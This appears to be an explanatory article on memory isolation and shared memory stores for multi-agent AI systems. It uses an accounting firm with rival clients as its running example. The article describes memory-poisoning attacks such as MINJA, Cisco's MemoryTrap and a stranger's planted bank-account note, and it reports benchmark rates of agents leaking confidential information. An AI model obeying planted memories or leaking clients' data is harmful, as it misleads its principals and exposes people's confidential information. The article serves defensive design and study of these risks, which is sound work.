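# Memory isolation and opt-in shared knowledge bases in multi-agent systems

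## Agents, their memory and the people they act for

Memory isolation in a multi-agent system means that one AI agent can neither read nor change what another has stored. An opt-in shared knowledge base is a separate store that several agents use together, but only after someone with the authority to do so has turned sharing on. Both now matter in practice because many agents keep notes between conversations, and one organisation may run several agents at once for different people.

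For example, an accounting firm might use three AI agents. Ana, an accountant, uses one to help her look after a client called Orchard. Her colleague Ben uses another for Pine, Orchard's main rival. The third answers questions from the public on the firm's website.

### What an agent is and why it keeps notes

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and acts on someone's behalf. On each turn, the model receives text, such as a request or a search result, and produces either a reply or an instruction to a tool, for example to open a ledger or send an email. The software around the model carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task ends.

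The model normally stays the same while an agent works. Any information it uses beyond its training must be in the context window, the text the model processes to produce its next output. Developers have made these windows much larger, which helps within a session. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the window automatically carries over to the next session, however large the window is.

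Memory, the information an agent stores and can bring back in a later session, fills that gap. *Agent memory*, a guide from an industry body called the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), defines memory more broadly as anything that outlasts a single call to the model, including the saved state of a half-finished job. The information that outlasts a session matters most for questions of sharing.

### The life of one note

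Suppose Ana tells her assistant that Orchard will probably bid about £4.2 million a year for a hospital catering contract. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides what happens next into formation, evolution and retrieval.

Formation is when the model writes the note. When the conversation ends, the software prompts the model to pick out what may be useful later, and the model writes: "Orchard will bid £4.2 million a year for the hospital catering contract." The note leaves out the word "probably". Lin and colleagues describe similar errors in an experiment, where agents' stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions.

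During evolution, the software adds the new note to the existing store. It may merge the note with an older one on the same contract, mark the older one as out of date, or keep both.

Retrieval means selecting stored records and placing them in the context window. Two weeks later Ana asks for a cash-flow forecast. A small model turns her request into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning; it did the same for every note when the note entered the store. The software then compares the lists, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

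cos(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

Here q is the list for the request and n is the list for a note, and a higher score means a closer match in meaning. The software gives the model the few notes with the highest scores, along with Ana's request. The model then writes a forecast that includes the £4.2 million figure, but Ana may never see the note it came from.

Hu and colleagues describe this kind of search as the default in most agent memory frameworks. They also note that a system required to return a fixed number of notes will do so whether or not the notes are relevant. Without subscripts, their formula for retrieval is m = R(M, o, Q), where the retrieved text m depends on the store M, the agent's current observation o, and the task Q. The formula has no separate term for what the reader is entitled to see. This does no harm while M holds only Ana's notes. If M also holds Ben's, and nobody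 has added a further rule, similarity decides which notes Ana's assistant receives, and two companies competing for the same contract will produce very similar notes.

### Forms of memory, and which ones spread by mistake

The simplest form of memory is a text file. Many coding agents read a file named AGENTS.md, where people write build commands and team conventions. OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI assistants, keeps dated files of daily notes and summarizes the lasting facts in a shorter file. An advantage of such files is that people can open and correct them, but any other agent with access to the folder can open them too.

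A vector database stores each note with its embedding, which is used for similarity search. When several agents share a database, a label may be the only thing that shows whose note it is. Unless the operator has given each agent its own partition, the notes then stay separate only if every search filters by that label, since a search without the filter covers everyone's notes.

Structured records hold facts in set fields, such as a client's filing date or preferred format. Mem0, a popular memory framework, has layers for a conversation, a session, a user and an organisation, according to AAIF. Filing one user's information in the organisation layer exposes it to colleagues who were not meant to see it.

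Session transcripts and summaries are probably the easiest to share by accident, because nobody selects what goes into a transcript. It can hold the output of tools as well as the conversation, so a request to total Orchard's invoices may leave a good part of the ledger in the record. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* documents that, by default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can list, read and search every agent's sessions on the same installation, including other users' transcripts. An operator who has not read the page gets this sharing without having chosen it. The developers treat one installation as one circle of people who trust each other. They offer settings that narrow the access, and tell operators with mutually hostile users to run separate installations.

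When a long session outgrows the context window, the software replaces older text with a summary. The summary can also lose the source of a statement, or the fact that someone gave it in confidence. AAIF warns that even after the original conversation is deleted, its contents may survive in a summary, an extracted profile, a cache or a downstream shared store.

### Principals and trust levels

A principal is a person or organisation that an agent acts for and takes instructions from. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in a similar sense. The principals there are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. The model may still consider other people's interests, but it does not take instructions from them.

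The same document covers an agent that meets another agent working for someone else, for instance in a negotiation. The other agent is not a principal, so Claude need not follow its instructions. Claude should also treat commands inside documents, search results and other material as information about what the material contains. Under these rules, Ana's assistant could use a note by Ben's assistant as information but would not have to follow any instructions in it.

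Anthropic also uses "trust" to mean how much weight the model should give to each principal. An agent's trust level is instead how far people can rely on the agent, given who can send it text, what it may read and what it may do. Who can send it text matters because models follow instructions that they should not. OpenClaw advises operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools in effect shares its authority to use them.

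An agent's principal and its trust level vary independently. Ana's and Ben's assistants deserve equal trust because the same firm set them up with the same safeguards, but they serve rivals. The website agent has the same owner, but any stranger can write to it. Grouping agents by trust level alone would pool Orchard's and Pine's information, and grouping them by owner alone would also add the public website to that pool.

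### The accounting firm's three agents

The firm has given its agents these powers:

| | Ana's assistant | Ben's assistant | Website agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Ana, in her work for Orchard | Ben, in his work for Pine | The firm, in its dealings with the public |
| Who can send it text | Ana, and Orchard's staff by email | Ben, and Pine's staff by email | Anyone |
| What it may read | Orchard's ledgers, contracts and mail | Pine's ledgers, contracts and mail | The firm's public pages and its appointment calendar |
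| What it may do | Draft documents, email Orchard, file tax returns once Ana approves them | Draft documents, email Pine, file tax returns once Ben approves them | Answer questions and book appointments |
| Trust level | High | High | Low |

Each agent keeps its own notes. Ana's assistant has stored these:

- "Orchard will bid £4.2 million a year for the hospital catering contract."
- "Orchard wants payment reminders to go out after 30 days."
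- "The tax office's filing portal rejects attachments above 10 MB. Split them first."

Ben's assistant has stored these:

- "Pine is short of cash until September and is asking its bank for a loan."
- "Pine wants payment reminders to go out after 14 days."
- "The filing portal logs users out after 20 minutes. Save the draft before checking figures."

The website agent has stored these:

- "The office closes at 3 pm on Fridays in August."
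- "A visitor asked for a payroll quote for twelve staff and left a phone number."
- "A visitor says the firm has a new bank account for client payments," followed by an account number.

Some of the notes are much safer to share than others. The two about the filing portal would help every accountant in the building and reveal nothing about a client. Orchard's bid and Pine's cash problem could do serious damage if the other client learned of them. The reminder periods are hardly secret, but each is right for only one client. Even the website agent, with its low trust level, has the visitor's phone number to protect.

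### Who learns something, and what influences an agent

Confidentiality concerns who learns something. If Ben's assistant retrieves Orchard's bid, confidentiality has failed even if the figure never appears in Pine's offer. Integrity concerns what influences an agent. If Ana's assistant picks up the visitor's account number and prints it on Orchard's next invoice, integrity has failed because a stranger has influenced the firm's work, even though no secret has leaked. Lin and colleagues list both among the objectives of memory security, along with keeping legitimate memory available and keeping someone accountable for it. They also observe that integrity can fail without an attacker, for example when an authorised summariser turns a tentative remark into an apparent fact.

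The danger of letting one agent read another's notes depends on which agent is reading. If the website agent can read Ana's notes, it could expose Orchard's secrets to the public. Letting Ana's assistant read the website agent's notes exposes few secrets, but it brings text from strangers into the work of an agent that can email clients and prepare tax returns.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which models one agent with many users, turns both concerns into fixed constraints. The agent may reveal a user's information only to principals the policy authorises, and it may not satisfy a request from someone with less authority at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more. The second constraint helps little with Ana and Ben, who are equals. A rule in *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agent memory that several principals may share, fits their case better. Under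 this rule, what a principal says has authority only over that principal. If Ben says that reminders go out after 14 days, an agent must follow that when it works for Pine, but not when it works for Orchard.

*SAFE-Mem* counts an attack as successful once an agent relies on a stored statement as a preference, decision, policy or permission that no entitled principal expressed. Storing or reporting the statement does not count. The website agent may therefore store what the visitor said about the bank account, as long as no agent treats it as the firm's decision.

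### From messages to common stores

Early multi-agent systems kept agents' memories separate, mainly for engineering reasons. Hu and colleagues recount that each agent had a local memory and the agents exchanged what they needed in messages. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) gives ChatDev and AutoGPT as examples of systems in which agents work in sequence and pass on their results through prompts. Keeping memories separate prevented agents from interfering directly with one another's memory, but it also made them repeat work, left each with only part of the information, and required more messages as teams and tasks grew.

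Developers responded with common stores: a single vector database, a shared document, or a "blackboard" on which every agent posts and reads. These gave a team a lasting record for planning and handing over work. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) lists three usual layouts: a private store for each agent, one central store, and a hybrid in which agents keep their own observations and share a summary. Centralisation also creates technical problems. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) mentions the work of keeping copies synchronised, stale shared information, and a noisy general context. Hu and colleagues add clutter, agents competing to write to the same place, and a lack of access control based on roles and permissions.

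That last gap was tolerable while the agents formed one team on one task. According to *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, most work on multi-agent memory still concerns efficient coordination within individual tasks. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark by Ren and colleagues with test cases from medical, office, education and household settings, describes a shift in use from personal chatbots to institutional assistants, where people with different roles write to and query a shared memory. The paper describes this situation as insufficiently studied. The accounting firm faces it as soon as it connects its three agents to one store, because Ana's and Ben's assistants have no joint task and their clients have good reason to want the assistants' memories kept separate.

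## Why agents should not read one another's memory by default

Connecting the firm's three agents to one store would take little work. The case against doing so, unless someone has decided on it, rests on five premises:

1. People give information to a particular recipient for a particular purpose.
2. Nobody can rely on a model to withhold what is in its context window.
3. Retrieved text can steer an agent as well as inform it.
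4. The agent that reads a note may have powers that the note's writer lacks.
5. The people affected rarely see what an agent has read.

If all five premises hold, letting one agent read another's notes exposes people to harms they did not agree to and would probably not notice. A sensible default is therefore no access, with exceptions made by someone who has the authority to make them. The argument concerns only the default, so it still allows a good deal of sharing. It is weaker when a premise fails, for instance when two agents work for the same person on the same job.

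### Information comes with a purpose and a recipient

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists the five parameters of such a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it flows, called the "transmission principle". Changing any of them can make a proper flow improper. A clinic may send a patient's history to a specialist, but giving the same history to an insurer for marketing would break the norms under which the patient supplied it.

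The same reasoning applies to Orchard's bid. Orchard told Ana the figure in confidence so that she could plan its finances, and her assistant needs it for that work. If Ben's assistant retrieves the figure, both the recipient and the purpose change. Ben's assistant counts as a recipient even though it is a program, because it drafts Pine's documents and the figure could influence a draft before any person at Pine sees it.

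The theory also explains why agents can share the notes about the filing portal, which no client supplied in confidence. Dividing information into secret and not secret would miss cases in between, such as Orchard's preference for reminders after 30 days, which Orchard's staff and Ana may know but Pine should not.

Contextual integrity does not supply the norms it depends on. Someone has to know what an accounting firm's clients expect, for example, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases.

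### Tests of model discretion

If models applied such norms reliably, the firm could pool everything and leave the judgement to them. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ConfAIde, a benchmark with four tiers. In the hardest, a model reads the transcript of a meeting in which three people discuss a secret about a fourth, who joins them later. It then writes a summary or a list of tasks that should leave out the secret but include a public fact, such as a deadline. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although both had instructions to protect privacy. The tier had only 20 transcripts, and both models are long out of date. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, a later talk by one of the benchmark's creators, describes a similar failure in which a model wrote an email about a gift exchange that listed everyone's gifts and told people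 to keep them a surprise.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tests whether models with access to a person's stored memory reveal only the facts that suit the task. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 recorded facts each, covering matters such as health, money and legal trouble, and paired each person with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 judged which facts each task required and which would be out of place, adopting three different attitudes to privacy in turn, and the researchers kept only the judgements on which all three agreed. Each tested model then received the person's whole memory and wrote the message for each task five times.

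The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that a model reveals at least once where it should not. It ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for the open model Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also included only 44% of the facts that its tasks required, so its low violation rate partly reflects sharing less overall. GPT-5's rate of 25.1% accumulated over many tasks and repeated attempts, so it is not the share of facts leaked in a typical message. With one attempt per task, its rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and repeated attempts account for the rest. Stricter privacy instructions lowered violations mostly by making the model share less information of every kind.

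In one experiment, the researchers held the number of useful facts constant and added more and more facts that were out of place. GPT-5 committed steadily more violations, and its messages became no more complete. Pooling Ana's and Ben's client notes would change each assistant's memory in much the same way.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out two flaws in the benchmark's data: many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and a large part of the released labels are blank. Many of the blanks may come from the rule that all three attitudes had to agree.

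*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 125 office cases. In each, an agent searches simulated email, chat and meeting records, then writes to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague or an outsider. The records normally contain four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get. The models disclosed at least one item they should have withheld in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but passed on only 53% of the needed items, while GPT-5 passed on 93% and committed a violation in 27.8% of cases. GPT-5's violations rose substantially when users stressed that the task was important and asked for thoroughness. An instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered its violation rate to 21.3%, but also reduced the share of needed content it passed on by 12 percentage points.

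*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from this summer and autumn on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked protected information to an outside recipient in 32.5% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software around it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. All of them completed at least 95% of the tasks. These are stress-test rates, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. They are little guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use, but they show that an agent can complete a task and still leak protected information.

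Guo and colleagues also found that leakage varied with the kind of information, averaging 17.1% for credit-card details and 84.7% for personal preferences across the twelve agents. Agents seem to guard what looks secret. Much of what an accountant knows does not look secret, because a bid is just a price and a cash shortage is a routine fact about a business. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gives an example close to the firm's work, in which GPT-5.5 wrote to a charitable funder for a grant and included the applicant's internal cash balances, although the funder needed only the budget.

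### Notes that steer an agent

A model receives retrieved notes as text in the same context window as its instructions. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a prominent enough memory overrode the user's explicit request and determined which tools the agent used, in what order and with what inputs. Attackers exploit this through memory poisoning. They plant a false record or a hidden instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent retrieves it later, perhaps in a different session and on a different job.

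The best-known academic demonstration is MINJA (Memory INJection Attack), which researchers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The attacker has no access to the memory store and only sends the agent ordinary queries. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the researchers reported that over 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded and over 70% of attacks achieved their aim, across GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. According to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle electronic health records, these figures came from idealised conditions, and few people have studied how such attacks fare in realistic deployments. The three models are also small or old by current standards.

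Newer models appear to remain vulnerable. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, lists a 2026 paper that reports success rates of up to 99.8% for planting behavioural memories in GPT-5.5. Agents then used a planted memory in 60% to 89% of the cases that had passed the earlier stages of the attack. This conditional rate is not the success rate of a whole attack, a distinction Lin and colleagues make about work of this kind.

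In 2026, the networking company Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, a method of compromising Claude Code's memory that has since been remedied. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler explains that a single poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). He argues that an agent that reads another's memory takes on that agent's trust along with its data, including any malicious input it picked up. The interview gives no success rates, and Cisco sells security products, but the case shows that the problem has reached software in everyday use.

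None of this shows how often attackers poison memories in practice, but for the firm, frequency matters less than who can reach the store. A record planted by a stranger can affect Ana's work only if her assistant reads something the stranger could influence, such as the website agent's notes. The visitor's note about a new bank account is harmless in the website agent's own memory. In a shared store, it would closely match a request from Ana to prepare Orchard's next payment instructions.

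### Borrowed powers

When Ana's assistant reads a note from the website agent, the note can influence actions that the website agent has no permission to take, such as sending email to clients. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same problem in a compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. A user without permission to change that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing data because it had permission to write there and had no way to detect that it was using that permission for a user who lacked it.

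Hardy's remedy was to make the user pass a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would write the output with the user's authority. Similarly, Ana's assistant could act on the visitor's note only with the visitor's authority, which does not extend to the firm's invoices. This is hard to do in a context window, where text from many sources appears together. OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority. When agents share memory, that warning therefore extends to everyone who can message any agent that writes to the store.

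### Who would notice

Ana can at least see her assistant's finished work, but Orchard cannot see what Ben's assistant retrieves. The person with the best reason to object is usually the least likely to find out. A leaked figure may look like a competitor's good guess, and a planted instruction may look like the agent's own reasoning.

Even a careful check of each note as it enters the store can miss sensitive information that emerges only when notes are combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and later comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme. Each record is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the user is in counselling, as well as where and when. The researchers built 288 such cases and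 tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ordinary tasks that did not require the sensitive fact. The agents stated it in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases.

Those tests used one person's memory. A pooled store would hold more records to combine, from people who do not know what the others have written. If Ben's assistant notes that the client behind "Project Larch" needs a loan by August, and another agent notes that Larch means Pine, a reader of both learns that Pine needs the loan, which neither note reveals on its own. Yang and colleagues add that deleting the records afterwards does not undo what a recipient has learned. A refused read, by contrast, causes some delay and can usually be corrected the same day.

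### What the older access rules prescribe

Computer scientists worked out rules for shared systems decades before language models, and those rules treat the firm's problem with some precision.

#### Least privilege and safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Ben's assistant does not need notes about Orchard to do Pine's accounts, so it should not have access to them. The principle would let it read the note on attachment sizes because that note helps with its job.

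Another principle in the same article, fail-safe defaults, supports default separation even more directly. The designer should start from no access and list the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a missing permission comes to light when a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed because the access succeeds.

#### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

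David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed their model in the 1970s to protect military secrets. Every subject (a user or program) and every object (a file or record) has a level, which consists of a rank and a set of categories. One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Writing L for the level, s for the subject, o for the object and ≥ for "dominates", the two main rules are:

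- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o), often summed up as "no read up".
- s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s), or "no write down".

The second rule prevents a program that has read secrets from copying them to a place where people with less clearance can read them.

Suppose the firm gives Ana's assistant a high rank and the category Orchard, Ben's a high rank and the category Pine, and the website agent a low rank and no category. Neither assistant can read the other's notes, because neither level dominates the other, and the website agent can't read either assistant's notes. This is what the firm wants. But Ana's assistant also can't share its tip about attachments with Ben's, because any store Ben's assistant can read lacks the category Orchard. The rule depends on what the writer has had access to, regardless of what the note contains. Both assistants could write their tips to a store with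 both categories, but neither could read it.

Kenneth Biba's model of 1977 protects integrity with the same rules turned upside down. Writing I for a level of integrity, his strict policy reads:

- s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s), or "no read down".
- s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o), or "no write up".

These rules prevent reliable agents from reading unreliable text and unreliable agents from changing reliable records. Under them, Ana's assistant could not read the visitor's note about the bank account.

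Now suppose the firm wants both kinds of protection and uses its trust levels, high and low, for both models:

| Attempted access | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant reads the website agent's notes | Permits | Forbids |
| The website agent reads Ana's assistant's notes | Forbids | Permits |
| Ana's assistant writes to the website agent's store | Forbids | Permits |
| The website agent writes to Ana's assistant's store | Permits | Forbids |

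Each access violates one of the models. The same result holds for any set of levels if L and I are the same. Reading then requires both L(s) ≥ L(o) and L(o) ≥ L(s), so the levels must be equal, and writing requires the same two conditions. No information can move between levels. The website agent could not even pass on the visitor's request for a payroll quote, which the firm would want an accountant to see.

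The deadlock arises only if one scale is used for both secrecy and integrity. With separate scales, every agent in the firm can read a record that is low in secrecy and high in integrity, such as a checked guide to the filing portal. But Ana's and Ben's assistants cannot write such a record, because they have read client files and Bell–LaPadula forbids them to write at low secrecy. The website agent cannot write it either, because it takes text from strangers and Biba forbids it to write at high integrity. Useful sharing therefore needs a controlled exception, in which a person or a checked process takes a note from one side, confirms that it is correct and gives away no client's business, and publishes it under a new label. Bell and LaPadula allowed for something like this with "trusted subjects", which may write at a lower secrecy level because someone has established that they will not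 misuse the freedom.

#### The Chinese Wall

David Brewer and Michael Nash wrote *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) for businesses like the accounting firm, whose staff advise competing clients. They grouped records into company datasets, and companies into conflict-of-interest classes. Orchard and Pine would belong to the same class. A subject may read a company's records only if it has already read that company's data or has read nothing from that company's class. A new assistant could therefore start with either client, but once it had read Orchard's ledger, it could not read Pine's.

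Reading rules alone don't stop information from reaching a competitor through a third company's file. Suppose both assistants also work for a bank, which is in a different class. Ana's assistant could write Orchard's bid into the bank's file, where Ben's assistant could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that a subject may write to a company's dataset only if the reading rule lets it read that dataset and it cannot read unsanitised information from any other company's. Sanitised information is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. A trade average is a common example, but if the average covers only Pine and Orchard, Pine can use its own figure to work out Orchard's.

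A pooled store fails this standard at the first search. A similarity search for notes on the hospital contract would return some from both clients, which breaks the reading rule. An agent able to read both clients' notes could not then write to either client's file.

### Would more discreet models remove the need?

Some models already keep confidences much better than others. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios designed to make them overshare, and 12 of the agents leaked in more than half. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in only 13.7% and still included all the required information 81.2% of the time. Three simple countermeasures cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among agents that attempted the task, and also made them more useful. A training method in *It Takes Two* (2026) kept a small model's violations on the CIMemories test below 5% after 48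 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained version.

These results suggest that language models can be discreet, but not yet reliably enough to replace separate memories. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and still leaked in about a third of the tasks set by Guo and colleagues, though the two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. Its leak rate rose to 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, so the firm would have to test the model together with its software. Choosing a larger model may not help. Fu and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, perhaps because they were better at finding the sensitive details. An update can also make a model less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start to volunteer private facts, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

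Even a low leak rate adds up over many occasions. If a model reveals a secret with probability p on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n occasions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the probability of at least one leak in a hundred occasions is about 63%. Real failures cluster more than this. Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run and in 46.0% on at least one of five runs, where independence would predict about 86%. Some requests seem to cause leaks much more often than others, and a website that answers anyone's questions will sooner or later receive them.

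Discretion protects only confidentiality, so a model that never repeated a secret could still follow a planted note. Isolation and discretion work best together, because even Ana's assistant needs discretion when it writes to people outside Orchard about Orchard's affairs.

### Do agents with one owner need walls?

The firm owns all three agents, and some owners can hardly leak information to themselves. For example, a person who runs one agent for email and another for the calendar is the source, subject and reader of most of what those agents store. OpenClaw's default settings rest on a similar assumption.

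The firm is different because it holds other people's information. Orchard gave its figures to the firm for Orchard's benefit, and common ownership of the software does not change that. Employees already work under such limits. Ana may not discuss Orchard's bid with Ben just because they share an employer. In Fu and colleagues' office cases, agents generally leaked more within the company than to outsiders, and significantly more to superiors than to subordinates. An owner who relies on the model to judge who counts as an insider may find that it includes too many people.

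Even an owner with no clients may want to isolate agents' memories to protect their integrity. One person's email agent receives text from anyone who has the address, while another agent that can make payments may have less exposure to strangers. If the payment agent reads the email agent's memory, a stranger's text could trick it into misusing its authority, so the confused deputy problem can arise even with a single user.

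### The case for open sharing

The strongest practical objection is that separate memories make agents repeat work and miss things. William Lyon, a product manager at the database company Neo4j, gives an example from finance in *When your agents share a brain*. A "know your customer" agent verifies customers' identities, a credit agent assesses loan applications, and an orchestrator coordinates them. All three read and write one graph database. The first agent records that a new customer has opened an account with an unusually large deposit, and flags it as a risk. When the customer later applies for credit, the credit agent searches for his name and finds the flag.

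Lyon argues that three things go wrong without the common store. Both agents extract the same facts from the same documents, and their versions may differ. The credit agent may approve a loan that the other agent's findings should have stopped. And when a regulator asks why the firm approved the loan, nobody can trace the decision back to what the firm knew. A message from one agent to the other would solve part of this, but only if the sender knew that the recipient would need the information.

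The argument works well for the situation it describes. The agents work for one institution, on one customer, towards a joint decision, and a customer who applies for a loan expects the bank to consult what it knows about him. The first premise, that information came for a different purpose and recipient, therefore has little force. Separation can also cause harm, since an unseen warning can do as much damage as a leak. Lyon's article demonstrates a design and reports no measurements of accuracy or savings, but the problems it describes are familiar from any organisation whose departments do not share information.

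The design works less well when the agents' work diverges. Every agent in the example receives the same tools for the whole graph, so anything a customer tells one of them is available to all. Lyon mentions that the database's access controls can restrict this, which implies that some users will need restrictions. Even in the bank, an open store can share too much. Many countries forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him for suspected money laundering, and a credit agent with that suspicion in its context window could reveal it in a refusal letter.

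Sharing memory helps expose errors, because one agent's records may contradict another's, but it also spreads them. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent derived new procedures from flawed ones. Deleting only the flawed originals restored little of the lost performance. Deleting everything derived from them too restored more, but not all. If several agents derived notes from one another's, the clean-up would have to cover all of their stores.

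Some of the benefits of shared memory do not require agents to read everything. An auditor can search a log of every agent's decisions without the agents having access to it. The two tips about the filing portal can go into a common store after a quick check, which would save Ana and Ben most of the work that their assistants now duplicate. The rest of their notes concern two different companies, so they overlap little. The website agent could send each quote request to an accountant as a message, and a person would read it before any other agent stores it.

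## How information crosses between agents by accident

A shared store can cause harm even when everyone who writes to it is honest. Leakage, contamination and misattribution can all result from ordinary notes and requests, whereas deliberate poisoning requires an attacker. Suppose the accounting firm keeps all its agents' notes in one store.

Leakage is a failure of confidentiality. For example, Ben asks his assistant for a briefing on the hospital catering contract, and the briefing includes Orchard's bid.

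Contamination occurs when a rule that is right for one person affects the work done for another. Ana's assistant stores the note "Payment reminders go out after 30 days" without mentioning that the rule is for Orchard, and Ben's assistant uses it to set up reminders for Pine. Pine wanted reminders sent after 14 days, so its customers now get them 16 days late, while Pine is short of cash.

Misattribution means attaching a true record to the wrong person. The software files Ben's note about Pine's cash shortage under Orchard, and Ana's assistant then mentions a shortage in a letter to Orchard's bank.

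One slip can cause several of these failures. If Ana works out that the misfiled note is about Pine, information has leaked as well. The failures still need different remedies. Access rules can stop leakage if the records are labeled correctly, but misattribution makes the labels wrong. Contamination can happen even between colleagues who may read all of one another's notes.

### Searches that cover everyone

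Leakage usually starts when an agent searches memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. A customer's question about a bill will match those notes closely.

Searches also tend to return more than the task needs. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) tested the memory framework Mem0 with a question about what a login service depends on and how it can fail. Two stored records answered the question. Mem0 returned one of them, along with 17 irrelevant records. In a store that pools several people's records, some of the irrelevant ones may belong to other people.

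MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traced disclosures between synthetic users to this kind of pooled search. According to Lin and colleagues, the experiments showed that any one of three measures could block the path:

- partitioning the store, so that a search for Ana never touches Ben's records
- filtering by ownership, so that a search of the common store considers only records labelled as Ana's
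- checking the results, so that the software discards other people's records before the model receives them

The three measures can fail in different ways. *Structured Belief State* reports that AgentMemory, another memory system, failed its tests of separation between users, and a later bug report identified a shared search path that did not filter by agent. Partitions make that mistake less likely, but the software can still open or write to the wrong partition.

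Checking the results of a search would catch other people's records that a missing filter let through, but those records would already have taken up places in the results. If a search returns four notes on the hospital contract and two are Pine's, Ana's assistant is left with two, even if the store holds more of Orchard's notes. Liu and colleagues (2026) saw an extreme version of this in *Whose Credential Is It?*. They searched a store of logins from 99 simulated users and removed every retrieved note that did not seem to belong to the requester. This stopped an agent from using other people's accounts, but left it with no notes for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks.

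Agents can also leak information in the messages they send one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent receiving a message in ordinary language cannot tell what the sender meant to include from what it should have removed. Ana's assistant might ask a scheduling agent to find an hour "before Orchard's £4.2 million bid goes in", and the scheduling agent might copy the whole phrase into a calendar invitation. According to the paper, part of the problem is that most models are trained on conversations with one user, so they get little practice in tracking who may know what.

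### Conventions that outlive their context

In *No Attacker Needed* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues measured how often one user's convention spoils another user's task. They wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and tested them with GPT-4o in two kinds of shared system.

The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. It saves each question, some background knowledge and the code in a common memory, and reuses them as examples. The researchers ran it on two collections of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second, MURMUR, places an agent in a simulated Slack workspace, where it sees the full history of its conversations with every user.

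For each convention, the researchers chose up to three later tasks from other users to which the convention did not apply. The agent could do all of these tasks correctly without the earlier conversation. The researchers then added that conversation to the agent's memory, ran each pairing three times, and counted the runs in which the conversation changed the outcome.

The conventions were of three types:

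- Semantic conventions change what a word means. One user asks for the most frequent lab tests and wants microbiology cultures to count as lab tests. The next user asks the same question without that request, and receives a list that includes cultures.
- Transformation conventions change how the agent processes or presents a result. One user needs only "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard. The next asks how many times a patient visited the hospital in 2105, and the answer is "nonzero" instead of 1.
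- Procedural conventions change how the agent does the work. A Slack user agrees that messages containing links should not count as activity because they are usually automated. The agent later leaves them out when someone else asks for a ranking by total messages.

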